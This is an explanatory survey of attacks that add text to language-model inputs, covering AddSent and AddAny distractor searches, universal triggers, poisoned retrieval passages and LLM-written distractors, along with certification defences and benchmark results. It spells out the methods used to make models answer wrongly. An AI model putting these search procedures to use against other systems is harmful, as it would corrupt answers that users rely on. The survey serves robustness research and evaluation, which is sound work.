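# Attacks that add text: distractor sentences, universal triggers, and defences against them

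## What an attacker who can only add text is allowed to do

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. People often use such a model for classification, where it assigns the input one of several labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a request. Reading comprehension is similar, except that the model picks its answer from the words of a paragraph. An attacker can try to make the model fail at any of these tasks by altering the input. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but shifts the model's prediction to one the attacker chose.

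Some attackers can add to a text but cannot change what is already there, like a person who can comment under an article but not edit it. They may add a distractor sentence, which looks relevant to one particular question but does not change its correct answer, or a universal trigger, a fixed string of tokens that causes a chosen error on most inputs of a task. Attackers of image classifiers usually want changes too small for people to see. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that this aim often makes little sense with text, since a user trying to get past a model's safety training has nobody to hide the addition from, and that the addition can be longer than the request itself.

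Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access usually includes gradients, which the attacker can use to calculate how a small change to each part of the input would raise the model's error. Attacks that add text can work with much less access. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes one attack that needs the model's probabilities for each answer, one that needs only a few of its answers, and one that needs no access to the model at all.

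### The worst case as a training goal

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the model's output is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter goal: minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause on each example. They wrote it for images, where the attacker adds small numbers to the pixel values. For text it becomes

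min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, and E is the average over examples. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker may produce. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the member of S(x) on which the model does worst. The outer minimum is the defender's problem. Adversarial training, which means training the model on the worst alterations the attacker finds, is an attempt to solve both together. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no alteration in S(x) fools the model, but the formula doesn't cover alterations outside S(x).

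The formula keeps y fixed while x′ ranges over the whole set, which assumes that the original answer remains correct for every altered text. This assumption is usually safe for a barely visible change to a photograph but often not for added sentences.

A universal trigger is harder for the attacker to find, because the same addition α must be used for every input. The maximum therefore moves outside the average: max over α of E[ L(θ, x + α, y) ]. This quantity cannot exceed the average of the separate maxima. A model that withstood every tailored addition of up to ten tokens would also withstand every universal trigger within the same limit.

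### How large the sets are

Early work on provable robustness for text mostly let the attacker swap words. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word a list of permitted replacements, including the word itself, and let the attacker choose from each list independently. This perturbation set is called a substitution ball, and every text in it has the same length as the original. Each list holds up to eight near neighbours from a word-vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. At test time, they drop replacements that make the text much less probable under a language model.

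With eight alternatives for every word, a ten-word sentence has 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Real sentences have fewer, since nearly half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no neighbours close enough. But film reviews are long enough that the median one in their data has 10³¹ permitted versions, and the largest count is 10²⁷¹. The limit of one swap per word matters a good deal. When they linked words to their neighbours, then to those words' neighbours, and so on without limit, 19,122 words ended up in one group, which included both "excellent" and "terrible".

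An additive set works differently. The attacker may only add, so every original token remains, in its original order. Kumar and colleagues define three such sets for a prompt P and a budget of at most *l* new tokens:

- The suffix set holds every text of the form P + α, where the plus sign joins two sequences and α is any string of up to *l* tokens.
- The insertion set holds every text of the form P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of P on either side of the cut. The new tokens form one block, which can go anywhere.
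- The infusion set lets the attacker scatter single tokens τ₁, τ₂ and so on through the prompt, giving P₁ + τ₁ + P₂ + τ₂ + … + τₘ + Pₘ₊₁, with m no larger than *l*.

Every suffix is an insertion, and every insertion is an infusion. The table shows how each set grows for a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens. The last column assumes a ten-token text, ten added tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, and treats words as tokens so that the substitution ball can be compared with the other sets.

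| Perturbation set | Growth in size | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution ball, eight alternatives per word | 9ⁿ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| Suffix set | Vˡ | about 10⁴⁷ |
| Insertion set | n · Vˡ | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Infusion set | C(n + l, l) · Vˡ | about 2 × 10⁵² |

The suffix figure is 50,000 to the tenth power. C(n + l, l) counts the ways to choose which positions the new tokens occupy in the longer text. With ten new tokens in a text of twenty, there are 184,756 ways.

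A substitution ball grows with the text under attack, but the size of the suffix set does not depend on that text. Seven free tokens allow about 8 × 10³² suffixes, more than all the permitted rewordings of the median film review. These counts do not measure how easy an attack is, because nearly all the suffixes are gibberish and an attacker searches for a good one without listing the rest. But the suffix set is too large to check a model's answer on every member, or to cover by training on a sample.

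### What changes when the attacker adds instead of swapping

Swapping a word leaves the other words in their positions, so a defender can reason about each position separately. Adding one token at the front moves every other token along by one place. Distances that compare two inputs position by position, which are standard for images, do not apply to texts of different lengths. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-token deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that this distance is asymmetric if only insertions are permitted, because insertions can turn a short text into a longer one but cannot turn it back. The infusion set with budget *l* is exactly the set of texts within *l* insertions of the original.

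The defender also benefits because the original survives inside the altered text as a subsequence, so deleting the right tokens recovers it exactly. The erase-and-check defence relies on this. Deletion cannot undo a substitution attack, because the replaced words are gone. An attacker who can only add text also cannot remove the sentence that answers the question, or any other evidence for the right answer.

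But new text can change what that evidence supports. *NLI under the Microscope (2025)* gives an example. From "A group of people sitting around a rectangular table", a reader might infer that they are having a work meeting. If an added sentence says the people are toddlers, that inference no longer holds. A model that then drops it is reasoning properly, even though the original sentence is unchanged. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, or non-monotonic, because more information can undo a conclusion. By the standard in *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, an ideal reasoner revises a belief when new facts bear on it and keeps it when they do not.

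An attack therefore counts as a success only if the old answer is still correct after the addition. Jia and Liang call an added sentence compatible when it does not contradict the correct answer. People who build substitution lists try to ensure in advance that the answer stays correct by including only words of similar meaning, but no comparable list exists for free text. The position of the added text also matters. Jia and Liang put their sentences at the end of the paragraph, partly because a sentence in the middle can break the link between a pronoun and the person it refers to. In the infusion set, a single "not" in the right place can reverse a claim.

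Careful construction mostly prevents an added sentence from contradicting the correct answer. Jia and Liang read through 100 of the cases in which their grammatical distractor sentences had fooled one model, and found one contradiction. Their program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" to change the sentence's meaning, but the meaning barely changed, so the new sentence still contradicted the correct answer. One such case in a hundred hardly affects an average, but it would matter more to somebody claiming a guarantee for every member of the set.

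### Two opposite mistakes

Image attacks exploit a model's oversensitivity. The attacker adds noise that doesn't change the meaning of the picture, but the model treats the two pictures as different. Jia and Liang argue that their distractor sentences exploit the opposite weakness, which they call overstability, where the model fails to distinguish between texts that differ in meaning. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which share most of their words but describe different events involving different people.

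Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the paragraph supports the answer Prague. The attacker adds the sentence about Tadakatsu, which is compatible with that answer because it concerns somebody else in another year. A model that now answers "Chicago" has treated the sentence as if it were about Tesla. The model was too insensitive to the difference between the two names and the two dates, although it looks oversensitive because its output changed when the correct answer did not. A defender who simply makes the model react less to changes in wording could make this worse.

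Later language models show overstability more plainly, by keeping the old answer when a change to the task calls for a new one. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 programming problems in which they had flipped a decisive word, such as "max" to "min". They then ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant that the model had solved the old task. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests when the original function name was left in place, and this overstates how often the models adapted to the change, because broken programs fail too. *Recitation over Reasoning (2025)* reports an average performance loss of more than 45% on subtly modified school-level problems, even when the prompt stated that the wording was correct.

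*ReverseMath* (2026) describes a model that worked out the correct answer to a rewritten problem, −1, then rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative and gave 20, the answer to the original problem. Models returned to the original answer less often on newer benchmarks, which is consistent with their having partly memorized published problems. All three studies edited or rewrote tasks instead of adding distractors, so they provide little evidence about how often an added sentence would succeed, but they do show that never changing its answer does not make a model robust.

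### What a certificate proves

Testing a model with an attack shows what that attack can do, but a stronger one may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers the whole perturbation set. As Huang and colleagues (2023) define it, a certificate guarantees that f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in a stated neighbourhood of x, where f(x) is the model's prediction. If the neighbourhood consists of all texts within r edits, the certified radius is the largest r that the proof covers. Some certificates hold with certainty, and others hold with a high probability fixed beforehand. A certificate can also cover just one property of the prediction, for instance that a request the system labels harmful keeps that label whatever the user adds. If a certifier cannot find a proof, an attack may or may not exist.

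Attacks thus give an upper bound on the share of examples where a model withstands every permitted change, and certificates give a lower bound. On film reviews, Jia and colleagues attacked a model trained with random word swaps, and it remained correct on 35.2% of examples, but they could certify only 0.3%. The true share lies between those numbers, a range too wide to be very informative. For a model they had trained with certification in mind, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%.

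A certificate proves that the model's prediction stays the same for every addition in the allowed set, but depending on how the set is defined, some of those additions may change the correct answer. In the example of the people at the table, a certificate over all short suffixes would prove that the model still predicts a work meeting after it reads about the toddlers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed the same problem with images of handwritten digits. They took a model with a certified accuracy of 87% and altered images by hand, within the certified limits, so that human judges saw a different digit. The model's predictions agreed with the judges on 12% of those images. They also proved that a distance measure that always ranks inputs with the same true label as closer than inputs with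 different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Limiting an additive set to compatible additions would be similarly hard, since deciding whether the old answer still holds after a new sentence means working out the answer to the longer text.

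## Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

Jia and Liang tested their added text on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. A model answers by marking where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model found. It ranges from 0 for no words in common to 100 for an exact match. In 2017 the best system averaged an F1 of 84.7, and people averaged 91.2. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood the paragraphs as well as their scores suggested, because a model could answer many of the questions by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question.

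### How AddSent writes a sentence

Their main attack, AddSent, turns the question into a distractor sentence. One example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program first alters the question so that a statement answering the new question will not answer the old one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in a word-vector space, where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". Where possible, it uses a neighbour that is the same part of speech. If the program finds nothing to change in the question, it leaves the paragraph as it was.

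The next step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang divided answers into 26 types and picked one fake answer for each by hand. Any person's name, for example, is replaced with "Jeff Dean". The correct answer to the ABC question was a proper noun that their software had not classified as any particular kind of name, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".

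About 50 hand-written rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The rule used here applies to questions made of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It puts the fake answer between the two phrases, which gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

That sentence is odd but grammatical, while many others that the rules produce are ungrammatical. In the fourth step, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each edit the sentence separately. Three more workers then remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. For the ABC question, the editors have little to fix, and the other three only need to confirm that a statement about NBC's foreign business does not answer a question about ABC's domestic business. AddSent adds each remaining version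 in turn to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that leads the model to give the worst answer.

Among 100 distractor sentences that had fooled one model, Jia and Liang found seven with small grammatical errors that the workers who edited them had missed, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." The workers also sometimes made changes of their own. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor became "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

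### Less access, more access

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model, so an attacker can prepare the sentence before knowing which model it will be used against.

AddAny needs much more access than AddSent and ignores grammar. It starts with ten words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, then improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question. For each candidate it queries the model for the probability p(a) of every possible answer a, and it keeps the word that minimises the expected score,

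Σₐ p(a) · F1(a, a\*),

where a\* is the correct answer. Jia and Liang use this sum because the score of the model's single best guess stays flat until the guess changes, which tells the search nothing about whether it is getting closer. The sum falls a little whenever probability moves away from the correct answer.

The search stops once the model's best guess shares no words with the correct answer. Otherwise it continues for up to six passes over the ten positions. After the third pass, it adds four new random starting sequences and works on all of them in parallel. With a ten-word question, one pass over one sequence takes about 300 queries, so a full search takes thousands. The result is usually gibberish containing many words from the question. The added text could contradict the correct answer, but Jia and Liang read 100 successful cases and found no contradictions.

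AddCommon is the same search without the question's words. They included it to see whether an attack could work without borrowing from the question.

### What happened to the models and to people

Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set because the searches were slow. They designed the attacks using two systems, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. Each had a single-network version and an ensemble version, which combines the predictions of several networks. The table gives each version's average F1.

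| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |

Under AddAny, the four models' average score fell to 6.7. The BiDAF ensemble, the most accurate on the original questions, scored lowest.

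Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve models they had not used during development, to check that they had not just tuned it to these four. Average F1 across all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Models that scored well on the original questions did not necessarily score well under attack. One ensemble fell from 80.1 to 35.0, while the weaker Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3 to 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under attack, at about 46. Jia and Liang guess that this is because Mnemonic Reader has a layer that relates distant parts of the paragraph, which could help it find all the evidence for the correct answer.

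AddOneSent lowered the sixteen models' average score to 46.6. So about three quarters of the total drop came from adding a sentence chosen without access to the model, and the rest came from picking the worst of several versions.

These losses would mean little if the added sentences also misled people. Jia and Liang gave each paragraph and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent. AddSent exaggerates the human drop because it keeps the worst result out of as many as five, and one group in five may well slip up on an easy question. AddOneSent removes this effect, and there people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points against nearly 29 for the models. When people answered wrongly under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases. Chance slips can't explain the models' losses,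 since a trained model always gives the same answer for the same text.

Jia and Liang did not test people on AddAny because the search needs too many queries, so their human scores apply only to the grammatical attacks. Ten words of gibberish seem unlikely to mislead many readers.

### Which questions were most at risk

Jia and Liang took questions that a model had originally answered exactly right and compared those it still got right under AddSent with those it now got wrong. In 96.6% of the failures, the model's answer came from the added sentence. The BiDAF models also sometimes gave very long answers. They predict the start and end of an answer independently, so the predicted end could fall in the distractor while the start stayed in the original text. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development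 set.

Distractors fooled models more often on long questions than on short ones. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes but only 11.8% of its failures. AddSent may change just one word, which leaves most of a long question intact, so the distractor still looks like a close match. In a short question, changing one important word can make the distractor plainly irrelevant.

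Models also did better when the question repeated the wording of the paragraph. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. In those cases, the real evidence matched the question at least as well as the distractor did. Both patterns would be expected from a model that selects the sentence most similar to the question. This is the overstability that Jia and Liang set out to expose.

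AddCommon fits this account less well. Its sequences do not deliberately include words from the question, yet they cut the four models' average F1 to 46.1, close to their 43.4 under AddOneSent. Similar wording explains much of AddSent's success, but these models also had weaknesses that a search could exploit with ordinary, unrelated words.

### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker who cannot query the target model may still be able to query a different one and hope that the added text transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Jia and Liang tested transfer by building AddSent and AddAny examples against each of their four main models and running them on the other three.

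AddSent transferred well. F1 averaged 36.1 over all twelve pairs of different models, not far above the 31.3 they scored when the sentences were chosen against them directly. It was also lower than under AddOneSent, so a sentence that makes one model answer wrongly is more likely than a random one to do the same to another. AddAny transferred much less well, with an average F1 of 51.0 over the same pairs, compared with 6.7 for the models it had targeted. The main exception was the pair of BiDAF systems, where sequences built against the ensemble reduced the single version's F1 to 25.0.

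Without access to the target model, the grammatical sentence does more harm than the optimised gibberish, which reverses the ranking of the two attacks. A likely reason is that AddSent exploits a tendency that all these models learned from the same training questions, whereas a search over thousands of queries also fits the gibberish to the peculiarities of one network.

### The same idea in other tasks

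In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, pointed out that AddSent does not carry over directly to this task, because an extra sentence about the same subject can easily change the correct label. They instead added tautologies, which are statements that are always true. If p is the premise, "p and true" means the same as p, and the same holds for the hypothesis, so the correct label cannot change. Tautologies therefore don't need the compatibility checks that Jia and Liang had to pay people to do for their sentences.

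Naik and colleagues built three such tests from the development set of MultiNLI, a standard collection of premise and hypothesis pairs:

- The word overlap test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis.
- The negation test appends "and false is not true" to the hypothesis.
- The length mismatch test appends "and true is true" five times to the premise.

They chose these phrases because the best model's mistakes on ordinary examples suggested that it relied on shared words, negation and, less often, length. Every example gets the same phrase, so the attacker doesn't need to search for one or know anything about the input.

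On text from the same genres as the training data, that model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% on word overlap, 39.5% on negation and 48.2% on length mismatch, where random guessing gives 33%. The most robust of the six models fell from 73.7% to 58.3%, 52.4% and 63.7% in the same three tests. The added phrases are strange English, so Naik and colleagues asked people to label some of the examples. Their labels matched the original ones for 91% of the word overlap examples and 85% of the length mismatch examples, about the usual agreement on the unaltered data.

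On the negation test, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. False predictions of contradiction did not increase, although Naik and colleagues had expected them to if the models took "not" as a sign of contradiction. On the word overlap test, the share of errors that were false neutrals rose from 32.9% to 84.7% for the most robust model. Naik and colleagues think the models treated a high proportion of shared words as evidence for entailment, and added words such as "true" and "false" lowered that proportion because they appear in only one of the two texts.

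Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, applied distractors to RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with four options per question. Their version of AddSent runs without human editors. The program changes names, numbers and one other word of the question, much as Jia and Liang's does. If it finds nothing to replace, which happened for 28.9% of the questions, it inserts "not". It then completes the altered question with a wrong option and puts the resulting sentence at a random point in the passage. It does this twice, with a different wrong option each time. In one passage, a boy named Everett tries to persuade Mr. Hanson to pay for a skateboard park. The altered passage also includes "Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children." Building an art centre is one of the wrong options, so the distractor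 matches both the question and an answer the model can choose.

The models in this study were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and they did better than their predecessors, though unevenly. BERT dropped from 68.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. XLNet dropped from 79.9% to 54.1%, RoBERTa from 83.7% to 62.3%, and ALBERT, the best of the four, from 86.0% to 69.2%. People answered all of the original questions correctly and 89.8% of the altered ones. Si and colleagues attributed the human errors to misreadings unrelated to the distractors. With 50 questions in each sample, a ten-point difference is about five answers, so the gap between people and ALBERT is less certain than the one Jia and Liang measured.

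### How later models score

Models trained specifically for SQuAD have closed most of the gap since 2017. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary SQuAD questions. The best F1 was 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, about nine points below the score on unaltered questions, while people had lost 3.4 points on AddOneSent. The best models also scored between 76.8% and 90.6% on the different parts of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, well above the 2018 results.

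The 84.1 is probably not comparable with the 36.4 of 2017. Jia and Liang counted only the most damaging sentence for each question, but the downloadable file contains all the versions, 2,560 in total from 1,000 questions. An average over that file includes the less damaging sentences, which would explain why AddSent now looks barely harder than AddOneSent. Gupta and colleagues also found that the downloadable files include 1,000 unaltered questions, which researchers have to remove before scoring. If they left them in, a model that scores 93.8 on unaltered questions and 85.0 under AddOneSent would appear to score about 90.

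Some published AddSent scores may still mistakenly include the unaltered questions. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) tested two small models on AddSent and counted only exact matches. Before any training on distractors, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) scored 54.0% on AddSent and 78.2% on ordinary SQuAD, while ELECTRA-base (110 million) scored 68.9% and 85.5%. One of the paper's breakdowns covers 3,560 questions, exactly the number in the AddSent file when the unaltered questions are included. The same breakdown implies that ELECTRA-small got 41% of them right, well below the reported 54.0%. The results support the view that small models remain vulnerable, but the exact drop in accuracy is uncertain.

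They attribute 20.7% of ELECTRA-small's errors to the distractor, far fewer than the 96.6% Jia and Liang reported in 2017. But the two figures measure different things. Jia and Liang left out questions that the model had got wrong before the attack, and nearly a third of ELECTRA-small's errors were partial answers, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos".

Research on larger language models has mostly used successors to these tests. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept only questions whose answers still appeared in the paragraph. On a set of 234 difficult questions, responses from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, contained the correct answer 93.2% of the time with the original paragraphs and 85.9% with the edited ones. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 92.3% to 81.6%. Wu and colleagues built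 this set from cases in which the edits had fooled older models such as BERT, so these drops describe the hardest cases. Without that selection, the edits lowered the older models' F1 by at most 1% on the same version of SQuAD.

Wikipedia editors can also delete and rewrite text, and this seems to have contributed to the models' failures. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of cases where an edit made an older model fail, compared with 71.5% of cases where the models stayed correct. Most of the failures therefore involved a change to that sentence, which an attacker who can only append text cannot make.

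Systems that retrieve documents face something closer to AddSent. They search a collection for relevant passages and put them into the model's prompt, so anyone who can add a passage to the collection can add text to the model's input. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that distracting passages can lower the quality of answers even when the prompt also contains a passage with the right information. The study used Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), adversarial passages reduced a language model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 35.09% to 24.56%. Passages that conflicted with the evidence reduced it to 22.81%, but those are not compatible additions, because they might reasonably make a careful reader hesitate too. The three percentages correspond to 20, 14 and 13 correct answers out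 of 57, so the sample may have been very small.

Language models can now also write the distractors. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, combine the fluency of AddSent with a search like AddAny's. One model receives a multiple-choice question and writes a longer version for each wrong option, adding material meant to lead a reader towards that option. A classifier rejects versions whose meaning has shifted, and a length limit keeps out versions that would be hard simply because they are long. The program then puts each remaining version to the target model several times and records r, the share of correct answers. A version with r = 0 counts as a success. The others go into a queue in order of their value

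V = exp(α / r) · depth^(−γ),

where depth is the number of rounds of additions so far, and α and γ are constants that Huang and colleagues set to 2 and 1. A low r gives a high value, so the search expands the most damaging versions first, while the second factor favours versions that took fewer rounds.

The attack lowered accuracy by about 45% on average across four sets of questions on general knowledge, common sense and elementary science. The twelve target models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, all from 2024. Before the search began, another classifier discarded questions that looked hard to attack, so the 45% figure applies to a persistent attacker who can choose the questions. The figure also depends on how reliably the program rejected versions whose correct answer had changed.

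## Irrelevant text and today's reasoning models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train some of them, known as reasoning models, to do this at length. This might protect a model from distractors, because a model that works step by step can leave out a sentence it doesn't need for any step. Arithmetic word problems are well suited to testing this, because each has one correct answer and a tester can easily add a fact that doesn't affect it.

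Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, created the GSM-IC test by adding one irrelevant sentence to problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added a single irrelevant clause in *GSM-Symbolic*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, describes the accuracy loss on GSM-IC as sharp and puts the largest loss in GSM-Symbolic at 65%. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both papers.

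### Varying the depth and the number of distractors

These tests used one distractor per problem, so they could not show how the damage grows with more irrelevant text, or whether it is greater for longer problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls the number of reasoning steps and the number of irrelevant statements separately.

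Their program starts with a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can find a path of calculations that leads to the quantity in the question. It then adds quantities outside this path, which may depend on those in the path, but nothing in the path depends on them. The program turns each node into something countable and each arrow into a stock sentence, then shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

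In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets on the Arts Campus. The Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets. The benchmark records this answer as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on a different campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution. This second distractor looks highly relevant, but the solution never uses the seafood total, so the correct answer cannot change. The graph therefore guarantees that distractors are compatible with the original answer,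 without human checks.

Yang and colleagues scored each solution in three ways:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be arithmetically correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy ignores the arithmetic, but the solution must include every dependency it needs and no extraneous quantities.
- Answer accuracy looks only at the final number.

A model can therefore give the right answer and still fail on the other two measures. Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. At five steps, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, so a user would have received wrong answers less often than these figures imply.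 Both models date from the first half of 2025.

Distractors did more damage in longer problems. Yang and colleagues summarise this with a rough power law,

E ∝ m^δ,

where E is the error rate, m is the number of distractors and the exponent δ depends on the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. Taken literally, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 1.3 at two steps and by 3.8 at five. But the 43% and 19% above mean that the five-step error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of only 1.4, and 3.8 times 57% would be more than 100%. The larger exponent can't describe step accuracy over the whole range, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

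Each distractor in GSM-DC is specific to one problem, whereas CatAttack adds the same irrelevant sentences to many problems, which makes them universal triggers.

### Random text and text that resembles the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) widened the test from arithmetic to eleven existing datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave each model four versions of every problem: one with no distractor, one with a random document, one with a random conversation between other people and a chatbot, and one with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Each version of the test had 2,766 examples. The table gives the average scores.

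| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

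Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80%, based on the model in the bottom row, whose overall score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The overall score is the harmonic mean of eleven scores, so the lowest ones affect it most, and this model's score on a test of customer service for a shop fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell by about 45%.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost only 4.5 points on competition mathematics (87.7 to 83.2) but 51 points on questions that combine several documents (84.0 to 33.0). Some of the second loss may be due to the distractors rather than the model. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that would help a model solve the problem, but that filter doesn't test for compatibility, so a generated passage that contradicted the evidence could have passed it.

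They claim that random text alone can undo a model's alignment, citing Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. However, their results table lists the 60.5 under hard negatives. The model scored 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random chat.

Lee and colleagues measured how similar each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. Accuracy fell from the least similar group to the most similar, while the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so distractor length does not explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues think the models use it to check whether the distractor is relevant. If so, the checking did not prevent the drop in accuracy. However, the high-similarity groups probably contain mostly hard negatives and the low-similarity groups mostly random text, so the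 comparison doesn't fully separate similarity from other differences between the two kinds of text.

Letting models use retrievers and calculators over several steps raised their scores on clean inputs, but when distractors were present, they scored lower than the same models without tools. An early mistake can lead a model with tools to search for the wrong thing, and the results then enter its context too.

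Other experiments give more direct evidence that a distractor's content matters more than its length. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test of formal logic, accuracy fell with 20 distractor rules but hardly changed with 600 tokens of neutral filler. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how similar the distractors were to the target while keeping their number fixed. More similar distractors lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. They did not lower accuracy in a task where the names in the question identified the relevant facts.

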